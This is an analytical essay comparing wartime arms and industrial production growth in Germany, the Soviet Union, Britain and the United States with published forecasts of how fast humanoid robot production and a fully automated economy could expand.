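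By the end of the war, German metalworking had 47 per cent more machine tools per worker than American metalworking. Ristuccia and Tooze find that most of the growth in Germany's stock of machine tools came from new purchases, many of them modern machines for mass production. American investigators had concluded in 1945 that German firms hoarded old, general-purpose machines as protection against inflation, and Ristuccia and Tooze accept that hoarding may have played some part.

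Germany might have been better off with fewer machine tools. Ristuccia and Tooze estimate that it could have had another artillery piece or a tractor in place of each one it installed. This expansion began years before the fighting, unlike the Hindenburg Programme of 1916, but in both cases Germany built more plant than it could fully use.

### Soviet arms and Soviet machines

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and soon occupied much of its industrial west, including the coal mines and steelworks of Ukraine. The table compares Soviet arms production with output of machine tools and steel. The 1940 steel figure comes from *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000), and the later ones come from *Russian arms production*, a page on a military history site. The tank and machine-tool figures are rounded, commonly cited official totals.

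| Year | Munitions, official index | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Machine tools | Steel (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 100 | 2,800 | 58,400 | 18.3 |
| 1941 | 140 | 6,600 | 44,500 | 17.9 |
| 1942 | 186 | 24,400 | 22,900 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 224 | 24,100 | 23,300 | 8.5 |
| 1944 | 251 | 29,000 | 34,000 | 10.9 |

Soviet tank output rose almost ninefold between 1940 and 1942, doubling every eight months. Over the same two years, machine-tool output fell by 61 per cent and steel output by 56 per cent.

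The official index understates the growth in Soviet munitions output. Harrison (1989), in *The Volume Of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944*, recalculated the growth from the quantities of each weapon produced and found a fourfold increase between 1940 and the peak in 1944, a doubling time of two years. Harrison explains that the official index seems to be based on yearly budgets for buying arms, and that arms prices fell rapidly during the war. If the price of a tank halves and a government spends the same amount on tanks as before, it gets twice as many, but an index of spending does not change.

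Soviet steel output in 1944 was 60 per cent of its 1940 level, and the country made nearly seven times as many munitions per tonne of steel as it had in 1940. Some of this increase came from imports and more economical designs, but most of it must have come from diverting steel from civilian users. Estimates of Soviet national income put gross investment at about zero in 1942 and total consumption at half its 1940 level.

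Harrison reports in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* that, on official figures, total Soviet industrial output was below its prewar level until 1944, despite the growth in munitions. The main reason was the loss of territory.

### How Soviet factories made more weapons

The Soviet Union saved part of its industry by moving it east. By the usual Soviet count, 1,523 enterprises, most of them large, were moved between July and November 1941, many to the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Workers dismantled the machines, loaded them on to trains and often travelled with them. Evacuation preserved existing capital without adding to it, and the machines produced nothing on the way. By the end of 1941 Soviet industrial output was about half its pre-war level.

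The Soviet Union could relocate factories quickly because the machines, designs and experienced staff already existed. The main T-34 tank factory moved from Kharkov to a railway-wagon works at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals in the autumn of 1941 and completed its first tanks there in December. A new factory would have taken a year or more.

The wagon works was one of many civilian plants that turned to war production. A tractor factory at Chelyabinsk took in evacuated tank and engine works, and a shipyard at Gorky built T-34s. Harrison writes in *Soviet National Accounting for World War II* that the Soviet Union had prepared its economy extensively for war before 1941, but he calls the mobilisation of 1941 and 1942 "far-reaching, violent, and uncontrolled" and says coordination returned only in 1943.

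Conversion to war production reduced the output of other capital goods. By commonly cited figures, the Soviet Union built 914 mainline steam locomotives in 1940 and only 9 in 1942. Machine-tool output probably fell below what was needed to maintain the stock. The country had about 700,000 machine tools in 1940. If each lasted 20 years, it needed 35,000 new ones a year to replace those that wore out, not counting those lost to the invasion. It made about 23,000 a year in 1942 and 1943.

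Soviet factories concentrated on a few models and changed them as little as possible. The labour needed to build a T-34 tank fell from about 8,000 hours in 1941 to 3,700 in 1943. These long production runs helped lower the prices that distorted the official index.

Allied supplies made up about 5 per cent of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942 and 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. These averages understate how important the supplies were for particular goods. The United States sent nearly 2,000 locomotives and tens of thousands of machine tools. The Allies also sent about 300,000 tonnes of aluminium, slightly more than the 283,000 tonnes that the Soviet Union produced between 1942 and 1945. Soviet plants could concentrate on weapons partly because other countries were making capital goods and materials for them.

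### Arms growth without growth in capital goods

Arms output doubled about every two years in Germany between 1941 and 1944 and in the Soviet Union between 1940 and 1944. Germany's stock of machine tools grew throughout, while Soviet production of new machine tools fell so steeply that the stock probably shrank. Soviet arms output was therefore a misleading measure of how fast the country was expanding its means of production.

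The invasion caused much of that fall, so a country may not have to cut its output of machines and steel to make more arms. The Soviet figures do show that it can quadruple arms output without producing more of either, if it already has enough plant to convert. The Soviet Union had built that plant in the 1930s. Harrison estimates that munitions output at its 1944 peak was 10 to 11 times the 1937 rate. This implies that it had already grown more than two and a half times by 1940, though he considers the pre-war figures less reliable.

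Soviet tank output grew by less than a fifth between 1942 and 1944. Output of capital goods and materials recovered as growth in arms production slowed. In 1944 machine-tool output rose by 46 per cent and steel by 28 per cent, while the official munitions index rose by 12 per cent.

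## Growth rates compared, and the robot forecasts drawn from them

People who forecast robot production often start from the wartime record. Their estimates for humanoid robots range from a few million a year after three years of expansion to a billion a year after five. The gap depends partly on which wartime figures a forecaster uses and how long they assume the growth would last.

### The cases on one scale

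In the table, "years of fast growth" is the longest run of years in which output rose by at least half each year. A dash means there is no single reliable figure. The figures for American rubber and aluminium come from the War Production Board, and those for German rubber from Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*.

| Case | Output at the start | Highest annual multiplier | Shortest doubling time | Years of fast growth | Lead time for new plant | Main source of growth |
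|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British shells, 1914–17 | 0.5 million | 12 | 3 months | 3 | about a year | Conversion, then new plant |
| US synthetic rubber, 1941–44 | 8,400 tons | 10 | 4 months | 3 | about a year at the quickest plant | New plant |
| US merchant ships, 1939–43 | 0.34 million tons | 7.0 | 4 months | 4 | 6 months to first launch at a fast yard | New yards |
| German synthetic rubber, 1938–43 | 5,000 tons | 4.4 | 6 months | 3 | – | New plant |
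| US munitions, 1940–44 | $2.8 billion | 3.7 | 6 months | 3 | – | Conversion, with new plant |
| US aircraft by weight, 1940–44 | 24.6 million lb | 3.7 | 6 months | 3 | 31 months to full output | New plant |
| Soviet tanks, 1940–44 | 2,800 | 3.7 | 6 months | 2 | – | Conversion |
| US machine tools, 1939–42 | $200 million | 2.25 | 10 months | 3 | – | More workers and longer hours |
| US aluminium, 1941–43 | 807 million lb | 1.75 | 15 months | 2 | – | New plant |
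| US 155 mm shells, 2022–25 | 14,000 a month | 1.6 | 17 months | 2 | about 3 years to full output at a German plant | New plant |
| German arms, 1941–44 | – | 1.6 | 19 months | 1 | 2 to 3 years | Earlier investment and reallocation |
| US steel, 1939–44 | 53 million tons | 1.25 (average for 1939–41) | 3 years | 0 | – | Utilisation |
| US manufacturing capital, 1940–45 | – | 1.12 to 1.15 (average) | 5 to 6 years | 0 | – | New plant |

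The last column is simplified, because most industries expanded in several ways at once. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) lists larger plants, new plants, extra shifts, newly trained workers, better methods and subcontracting for aircraft alone.

Growth usually slowed as output rose. By the War Production Board's count, American yards built 8,000 tons of landing craft in 1941 and 230,000 in 1942, a 29-fold increase, but output grew only 3.4-fold in 1943 and 1.9-fold in 1944. No product in the table grew by at least 50% a year for more than four years in a row. Falling orders caused some of the slowdown, so four years is not a physical limit.

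Industries that started small generally grew faster than large ones. New plants usually took a year or more to contribute much, so most early growth came from existing plants. American merchant shipping was an exception, growing fastest once its new yards began delivering.

A small starting base did not guarantee fast growth, as the production of 155 mm shells since 2022 shows. Synthetic rubber is a closer comparison because Germany's output in 1939, about 22,000 tons, was roughly the same as American output in 1942. German output then rose 5.3-fold in four years, while American output rose 34-fold in two. Germany had the technology first, so the faster American growth more likely came from the steel, equipment and labour that a much larger economy could spare.

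Shortages also moved from one stage of production to the next. According to the War Production Board, American factories first lacked machine tools. As the tools arrived, factories could use more metal than the mills could supply. Once metal supplies improved, components such as bearings, valves and small motors ran short. In the first 20 months after the United States entered the war, more items were behind schedule than on schedule. A forecast based on today's scarcest robot part may therefore account for only the first of several limits.

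### A billion robots from car factories

In 2025 Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated what would happen if robots became able to do many physical jobs. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, suggests that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. He bases the figure on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kg each they weigh 135 billion kg. He assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg and that converted factories could produce half as much weight in robots as they did in cars:

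135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg = about 840 million robots a year

Todd expects enough demand for this many robots because they would be cheap. A humanoid costs about $100,000 today. If costs fell 20 per cent with each doubling of production, a thousandfold increase in output would cut the price to about $10,000. At that price, the hardware for a robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour. He thinks the price could eventually fall to $2,000, because a humanoid uses about a tenth of the materials in a car.

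The costs of American war products fell more slowly than this. Lafond and colleagues' two cost measures fell only 4 and 7 per cent with each doubling of experience, excluding improvements that came with time. At those rates, ten doublings would reduce the price only to between $48,000 and $66,000. Even then, the hardware would cost only $1.80 to $2.50 an hour if the robot ran continuously for three years. Todd's case for high demand therefore depends less on how fast costs fall than on whether the robots can do the work and last that long.

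Maintenance is a larger uncertainty. A commenter in the online discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and might need two engines and three transmissions. Todd accepted that hardware costs could be twice his original estimate. The published article adds a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which roughly doubles the cost.

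American production in the Second World War provides a check on the calculation by weight. By commonly cited figures, American firms made about 4.5 million cars and trucks in 1940, which at 1,500 kg each weighed about 6.7 billion kg. All the airframes built in the United States in 1944 weighed 0.5 billion kg, or about 7 per cent as much, and Ford and the Eastern Aircraft division of General Motors made less than a tenth of them. If converted car factories produced 7 per cent of their previous output by weight, instead of 50 per cent, Todd's method would give about 120 million robots a year.

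This comparison is harsh, because car makers spent most of the war making trucks, tanks, engines and parts, and nobody tried to turn all their capacity over to airframes. A kilogram of bomber may also take more work than a kilogram of robot. But the comparison does show that the result depends heavily on the assumed 50 per cent. Commenters pointed out that humanoids have many more joints and motors for their weight than cars, and Todd agreed that he should have allowed for twice as much processing. He also passed on a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

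The weight calculation gives a possible level of output, but not how long it would take to reach. The five-year estimate comes mainly from the analogy with car makers' wartime conversion. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes almost 17 doublings, or one every 3.6 months for five years. In the table, only British shells and American synthetic rubber doubled that fast, each for a single year and from almost nothing. Todd notes that the increase would take 17 years at one doubling a year, and says it could take much longer than five years, especially if car factories proved unsuitable.

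Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, replied to Todd in the same discussion. He thought that American combat aircraft production had grown about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that if a country treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a war, production might grow tenfold a year for a couple of years and go from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

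These figures are inconsistent, because reaching a billion requires tenfold growth in all five years. One year of tenfold growth followed by four doublings would bring output to 1.6 million a year, and two tenfold years and three doublings would bring it to 8 million. Todd said that tenfold growth for five years "sounds like a lot", and that wartime industry had not quite achieved it.

The official counts in *Aircraft and Equipment* also show slower growth than Kokotajlo remembered. American factories delivered 2,883 bombers and fighters in 1940, 8,540 in 1941, 23,414 in 1942, 53,367 in 1943 and 73,903 in 1944. Output rose about eightfold in two years and 26-fold in four. It nearly tripled in 1941, then grew by factors of 2.7, 2.3 and 1.4 over the next three years. If humanoid production started at 10,000 a year and grew at the same rates, it would reach about 260,000 a year after four years.

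Both forecasters expect faster expansion if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) directs it. Todd guesses it could be 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the historical record. Kokotajlo expects production to reach a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of such AI arriving. He imagines a system that studies decades of manufacturing data, then plans within a week how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year. In his scenario, the refit takes six months. He also argues that physical bottlenecks cannot be as severe as people assume, because SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its competitor Blue Origin.

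The wartime cases give this argument some support, since better planning could have shortened many of the delays, though it would have done less to shorten the time needed to make special machinery. The comparison between two rocket companies has a similar weakness, because a fast company can expand by outbidding others for scarce parts, but an entire industry cannot.

### Epoch AI's six cases

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, made a more systematic estimate for Epoch AI, a research organisation. They assume that ordinary managers and workers carry out the expansion, and they mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots. They combine a forecast based on past surges in production with an estimate of how many robots today's factories and component makers could support.

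The robot forecasts start from recent growth. The last two columns of the table apply their estimate that a surge in demand makes the annual production multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times its usual value.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 | Doubling time with multiplier × 1.4 | Doubling time with multiplier × 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | – | – |
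| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | 16 months | 8 months |

Denain and Rivière give rounded ranges of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for the mature types (arms, drones and wheeled robots). Applying their multipliers to each mature type separately gives a wider range of 8 to 20 months.

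The researchers do not trust the six-month doubling time for humanoid robots. Production started from a few hundred, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because the machines cannot yet do much useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers have cut prices to more than 90 per cent below those of the American company Boston Dynamics.

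The estimate of 1.4 to 2.2 comes from six cases in which demand suddenly rose. For each case, the next table adds the ratio between the annual multipliers before and after the shock, a second ratio explained below, and the doubling time after the shock.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio of multipliers | Ratio of logarithmic growth rates | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
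| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 4.6 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 1.6 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.3 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | undefined | 5 months |
| World drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 2.7 | 30 months |
| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.70 | undefined | 16 months |

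Soviet tanks set the lower end of the range and American fighters the upper end, with American tanks and recent shell production between them. Denain and Rivière say that they used the most comparable cases, but their range would have failed to predict the other two of the six, rubber and drones. If the range included all six ratios, the doubling time for wheeled robots after a shock would be from 5 to 22 months.

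The rates after each shock are also averages, so they depend on the years included. Fighter deliveries grew by a factor of 2.6 in 1941, their fastest year after 1940, and by an average factor of 2.4 a year from 1940 to 1943. Both are below Denain and Rivière's 2.8, though Denain and Rivière may have started from an earlier year. Their Soviet figure of 1.91 averages in a year when tank output nearly quadrupled. For American synthetic rubber, the War Production Board's totals give a similar average factor of 4.5 a year from 1941 to 1944, but the yearly factors were 2.7, 10.3 and 3.3.

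The growth rate in the drone case, 1.32 a year, is labeled as FPV drones (small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera) but probably measures something else. Denain and Rivière write that FPV production grew from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, which is far faster growth. World output of all drones grew by about 1.29 a year between 2022 and 2025, so the 1.32 figure may describe the whole market. If so, the recent trend for drones already includes the wartime surge, and multiplying that trend by a wartime ratio would count some of the surge twice.

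### Multiplying the multiplier

The doubling-time formula uses the natural logarithm of the annual multiplier, which is the continuous growth rate. Multiplying the annual multiplier by a ratio *r* adds a fixed amount to this rate:

new growth rate = old growth rate + ln(*r*)

An alternative is to assume that a shock multiplies the growth rate itself by some factor *k*:

new growth rate = *k* × old growth rate

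These assumptions give different forecasts for a slow-growing industry. Wheeled robots double every 42 months, an annual multiplier of about 1.22. The first method multiplies this by 1.4 to 2.2, which gives annual multipliers of 1.71 to 2.68 and doubling times of 16 to 8 months. The second method divides the 42 months by *k*, which ranges from 1.6 to 4.6 in the fighter and tank cases, and gives doubling times of about 26 to 9 months. The two methods nearly agree on the fastest doubling time, but the second method's slowest is ten months longer.

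Neither method follows from an established theory of how industries respond to a shock. The second fails for an industry that was not growing before, since zero growth multiplied by any factor is still zero. It also gives implausible results for quadrupeds, which would double every two months at the fast end. Denain and Rivière's method avoids these problems, but its results for mature robots come mostly from the wartime ratios and only slightly from past growth in robotics. Under their method, even an industry with no past growth would double every 25 months at the slow end and every 10 or 11 at the fast end.

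A more direct test is to compare their scenario with the growth that followed past shocks. They suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and production is by then doubling every nine months instead of six. Three years of accelerated growth would raise annual output 50- to 150-fold, to roughly 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030. The table applies the three-year growth of several wartime products to the same starting rate of 200,000 a year.

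| Product | Growth over three years | Equivalent humanoid output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US machine tools, 1939–42 | 7.7-fold | 1.5 million |
| US fighters, 1940–43 | 14-fold | 2.8 million |
| US munitions, 1940–43 | 20-fold | 4 million |
| US merchant ships, 1940–43 | 30-fold | 6 million |
| US aircraft by weight, 1940–43 | 31-fold | 6.2 million |
| US synthetic rubber, 1941–44 | 90-fold | 18 million |
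| British shells, 1914–17 | 150-fold | 30 million |

Only shells and synthetic rubber grew by enough to imply 10 to 30 million robots, and both started from almost nothing. The other five imply 1.5 to 6 million. Humanoids might still grow like the first two, because they would also start small. At Todd's 80 kg each, 200,000 robots would weigh only 16,000 tonnes, a tiny share of world factory output. Their growth would depend on how quickly manufacturers could build the factories and obtain the parts.

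### Factories, workers and reducers

Factory construction looks manageable. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if funding is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Their example is a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric cars, a much smaller change than the wartime switch from cars to aircraft engines.

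Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the space needed on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where Agility Robotics makes humanoids. They assume that it could make 60 per cent of Agility's target of 10,000 robots a year, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Ten million robots a year would then need about 110 million square feet. American aircraft makers added 91 million square feet in 1941 and 1942 alone, so construction on this scale has a precedent in a much smaller economy. But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, 12 to 40 times fewer than they assume.

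Their estimate of the workforce is probably too low. Based on battery and car plants, they suggest that 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers could make 10 million humanoids a year. RoboFab plans to have 500 workers, and factories staffed at the same rate for their size would need nearly 800,000. Larger plants should use labour more efficiently, as Denain and Rivière point out. Even 800,000 is well under half of the 2.1 million people who worked for the American aircraft industry and its suppliers in 1943, so labour would not necessarily prevent the expansion.

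Most components are also plentiful. Manufacturers already make billions of cameras, sensors and bearings each year. Some specialised parts, such as torque sensors and planetary roller screws, would limit production to between 1 and 2 million humanoids a year if suppliers did not expand. Precision reducers are the tightest limit. These compact gear mechanisms slow a motor's rotation and increase its turning force, so a small motor can move a heavy limb. A humanoid usually needs 20 to 40 of them.

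The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any reducers. The equivalent limit for quadrupeds is 750,000. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators (the powered units that move joints) in each hand. Hands this dexterous could triple the number of reducers per robot, making the limit on humanoids much lower. Simple grippers can do many warehouse jobs, though, so early robots might not need such hands.

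Reducer makers can expand production because their products require tolerances of micrometres but no clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 under current plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

This may be the most optimistic part of their estimate. A 10-fold increase in three years means doubling every 11 months, and a 30-fold increase means doubling every 7 months. American machine tool output, which also depended on precise metalworking, grew 7.7-fold in its best three years. Reducer makers would also need more gear-cutting and grinding machines, so the shortage could move to the firms that build those machines. But reducer making is a small industry, and the world economy is far larger than the American economy was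 in 1940, which leaves more room to draw in workers and equipment from elsewhere.

Denain and Rivière allow for these delays in their final estimates for the end of 2030. Much of 2028 would go into building factories, leaving about two years of rapid growth in humanoid production.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would require unusual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million a year | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
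| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million a year | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million a year | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimate for humanoids is lower than the 10 to 30 million from the six historical cases, and closer to the results of applying most of the wartime products' growth rates directly. It deserves more weight than the reference-class estimate because it identifies what would have to expand. But component forecasts can miss later bottlenecks, as American planners found repeatedly between 1940 and 1943.

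### Counting only the surges

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a shock had forced production to rise quickly. They therefore left out cases in which a government ordered a rapid expansion and did not get one, such as the Hindenburg Programme and the American aircraft programme of 1917. Including them would lower the bottom of the range, perhaps to no acceleration at all.

A forecaster who picks individual products from a successful mobilisation can also overstate growth. In 1944 American production of the B-29, a very large bomber, rose about 13-fold, from 92 to 1,161, while production of training aircraft fell from 19,942 to 7,578. Total munitions output rose by only 9 per cent. Governments also favoured fighters and tanks, so the growth in their output partly reflects resources moved towards them.

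This matters less for estimating how many robots a determined country could make, because robots would be the favoured product. It matters a great deal for estimating the whole economy's growth from robot output, because other industries might have to give up materials, parts and workers.

Armies eventually had enough aircraft and ships, whereas robots that could replace workers cheaply might face strong demand for much longer. Denain and Rivière suggest that this market could be far larger than any in their table, and would give companies strong reasons to solve each bottleneck. But in 1942 the United States ordered car makers to stop making cars, and governments might not do the same for robots. Todd expected early profit margins of 90 to 99 per cent, but conceded that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the Second World War.

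### A slower view

Not everyone thinks production capacity will set the pace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. The systems would have to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and robots they depend on. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a technology journalist, puts the chance within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

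Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion reliable, affordable robots. This is slower than Todd's estimate. If each robot lasted three years, keeping 100 million in use would take about 33 million new ones a year, and a billion would take ten times as many. Starting from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, production would still have to double every 8 to 22 months for one or two decades. Many wartime industries grew that fast, but only for a few years.

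The larger disagreement is therefore about when the expansion could begin. Lee thinks that today's humanoids are far from adequate, especially their hands. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He compares humanoids with small delivery robots he saw working well at a university six years earlier. The company has grown considerably since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance costs and low profits limited their spread.

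Cotra thinks robots' limited intelligence is the main obstacle. If better software made existing bodies useful, manufacturers could build on the thousands of humanoids they already produce each year. She asked Lee whether he would expect production of good robots to keep doubling every year once it had begun to do so. He agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs would then be fairly predictable, but said it would still be hard to predict when the robots would become reliable enough. He noted that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases about ten years ago, yet nobody could say how long the remaining improvement would take.

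The wartime cases cannot settle this dispute, because governments mostly ordered products that already worked. Delays were longer when the technology was less mature, as with petroleum-based butadiene and new combat aircraft. A robot that could do factory work but broke down every week would face the same kind of delay before mass production made sense.

Lee also doubts that AI systems would have all the practical knowledge they needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Wartime manufacturers learned to make unfamiliar products within two or three years, but they could usually ask experienced firms for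 help.

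## Wartime growth against models of a fully automated economy

American manufacturing took five or six years to double its capital during the Second World War, even with the government paying for most of the new plants. Some economists and AI researchers expect a fully automated economy to double its capital in about a year, mainly because machines would replace workers, so labour would no longer limit how much capital the economy could use.

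Extra machines add less and less output when there are too few people to run them. With the weights Field uses, 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, ten times as much capital only about doubles output (10^0.3 ≈ 2). If robots allow labour to grow tenfold as well, output also rises tenfold, and the economy can invest ten times as much in new capital.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, describes labour as the main constraint on physical production. He estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would make little sense without workers to run them. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and he expects it to be able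 to control robots too, so the economy could manufacture its own workers.

The argument depends on how much each artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30 per cent a year, which would double it every 2.6 years. In one of their models, technology stays the same and savings pay for both ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth passes 30 per cent a year if:

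cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

At a savings rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. That is almost exactly their estimate of the cost of enough computing hardware to match a human brain, which excludes the robot body. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does the work of about four people, or $7,500 per worker. Including the robot would raise the necessary savings rate to about 27 per cent. But the price of computing hardware halves roughly every two and a half years, so the condition should become easier to meet.

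### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note, describes three stages of industrial growth. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. They say this increase could happen within a few years.

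This estimate is probably too high. Its factors overlap, because the best firms partly owe their lead to better workers, and it does not allow for the machines that twice as many manual workers would need. The wartime evidence is mixed, since productivity rose steeply in American aircraft plants but fell in manufacturing as a whole.

In the second stage, robots do all the work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots would first double, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI.

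One method compares annual production with the capital used to produce it. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, so on the simplest calculation it could reproduce that capital in two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation and better management to reduce this to a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that earned $240,000 a year would take five months. But its price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because manufacturers spread that cost over many years of production. If they normally spread it over ten years, doubling the number of robots every year would raise the factory cost per robot tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be far more expensive than building them in a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore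 lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace expensive human planning and design.

The world's robot population last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take around a year, but their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

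In the third stage, microscopic machines would copy themselves in days or weeks. Populations of animals such as fruit flies can double in days, which shows that such rapid copying is physically possible. But nobody knows how to build machines that could do it and also make everything else in a modern economy.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The total value of manufacturing includes goods, such as biscuits, that can't be used to build more factories, so it is a crude guide to how fast industry could reproduce itself. Binder instead uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. American military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for another war.

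Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) combines the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 sectors, with figures for the buildings and equipment each sector uses and how fast they wear out. Binder uses them to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. In such an economy, each sector's output has three uses:

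output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every sector's yearly output. A gives the materials that each unit of output uses up, D the capital goods it wears out, and B the stock of capital goods needed to produce it. The von Neumann growth rate, g, is the rate at which all sectors can grow together with no output left over. Because g is a continuous yearly rate, output doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ g months.

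Suppose an economy makes only one product, which serves as both material and machine. Each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of machinery, leaving 50 cents for additional machines. If producing a dollar of output a year takes a dollar of machinery, the stock of machinery grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 17 months.

A real economy also has to make its products in the right proportions. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Robots would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent.

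### How much delays slow growth

New capital takes time to start producing. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has a single capital good. Let K(t) be the capital stock at time t, a the new capital that each unit of capital makes in a year, and L the delay in years before new capital starts work. The capital that enters service now is what the economy made L years ago:

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

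If the stock grows steadily at rate g, then L years ago it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Dividing both sides by K(t) gives:

g = a·e^(−gL)

If a is 0.79 and the delay is half a year, the growth rate g is 0.59, since 0.79 × e^(−0.59 × 0.5) is also about 0.59. The delay lengthens the doubling time from about 10.5 months to 14. Binder's full model gives almost the same growth rate, 0.58, when all new capital takes half a year to begin operating.

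The table shows how Binder's results change as he adds more costs. "Emergency" means the Census Bureau's emergency capacity, which allows for maintenance. "Continuous" assumes that every plant runs 168 hours a week without stopping. He expects robot factories to fall between the two.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate, emergency | Doubling time | Growth rate, continuous | Doubling time |
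|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Plus construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Binder uses an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of building.

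Adding a shift to a wartime arms factory gave a one-time increase in its output. In a fully automated economy, where machines build more machines, running them for longer hours permanently raises the growth rate, because each new machine also spends more hours building others.

Robot costs matter more than Binder suggests in his essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, which says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and using ten times as much computing reduces the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from less than 11 months to 18.

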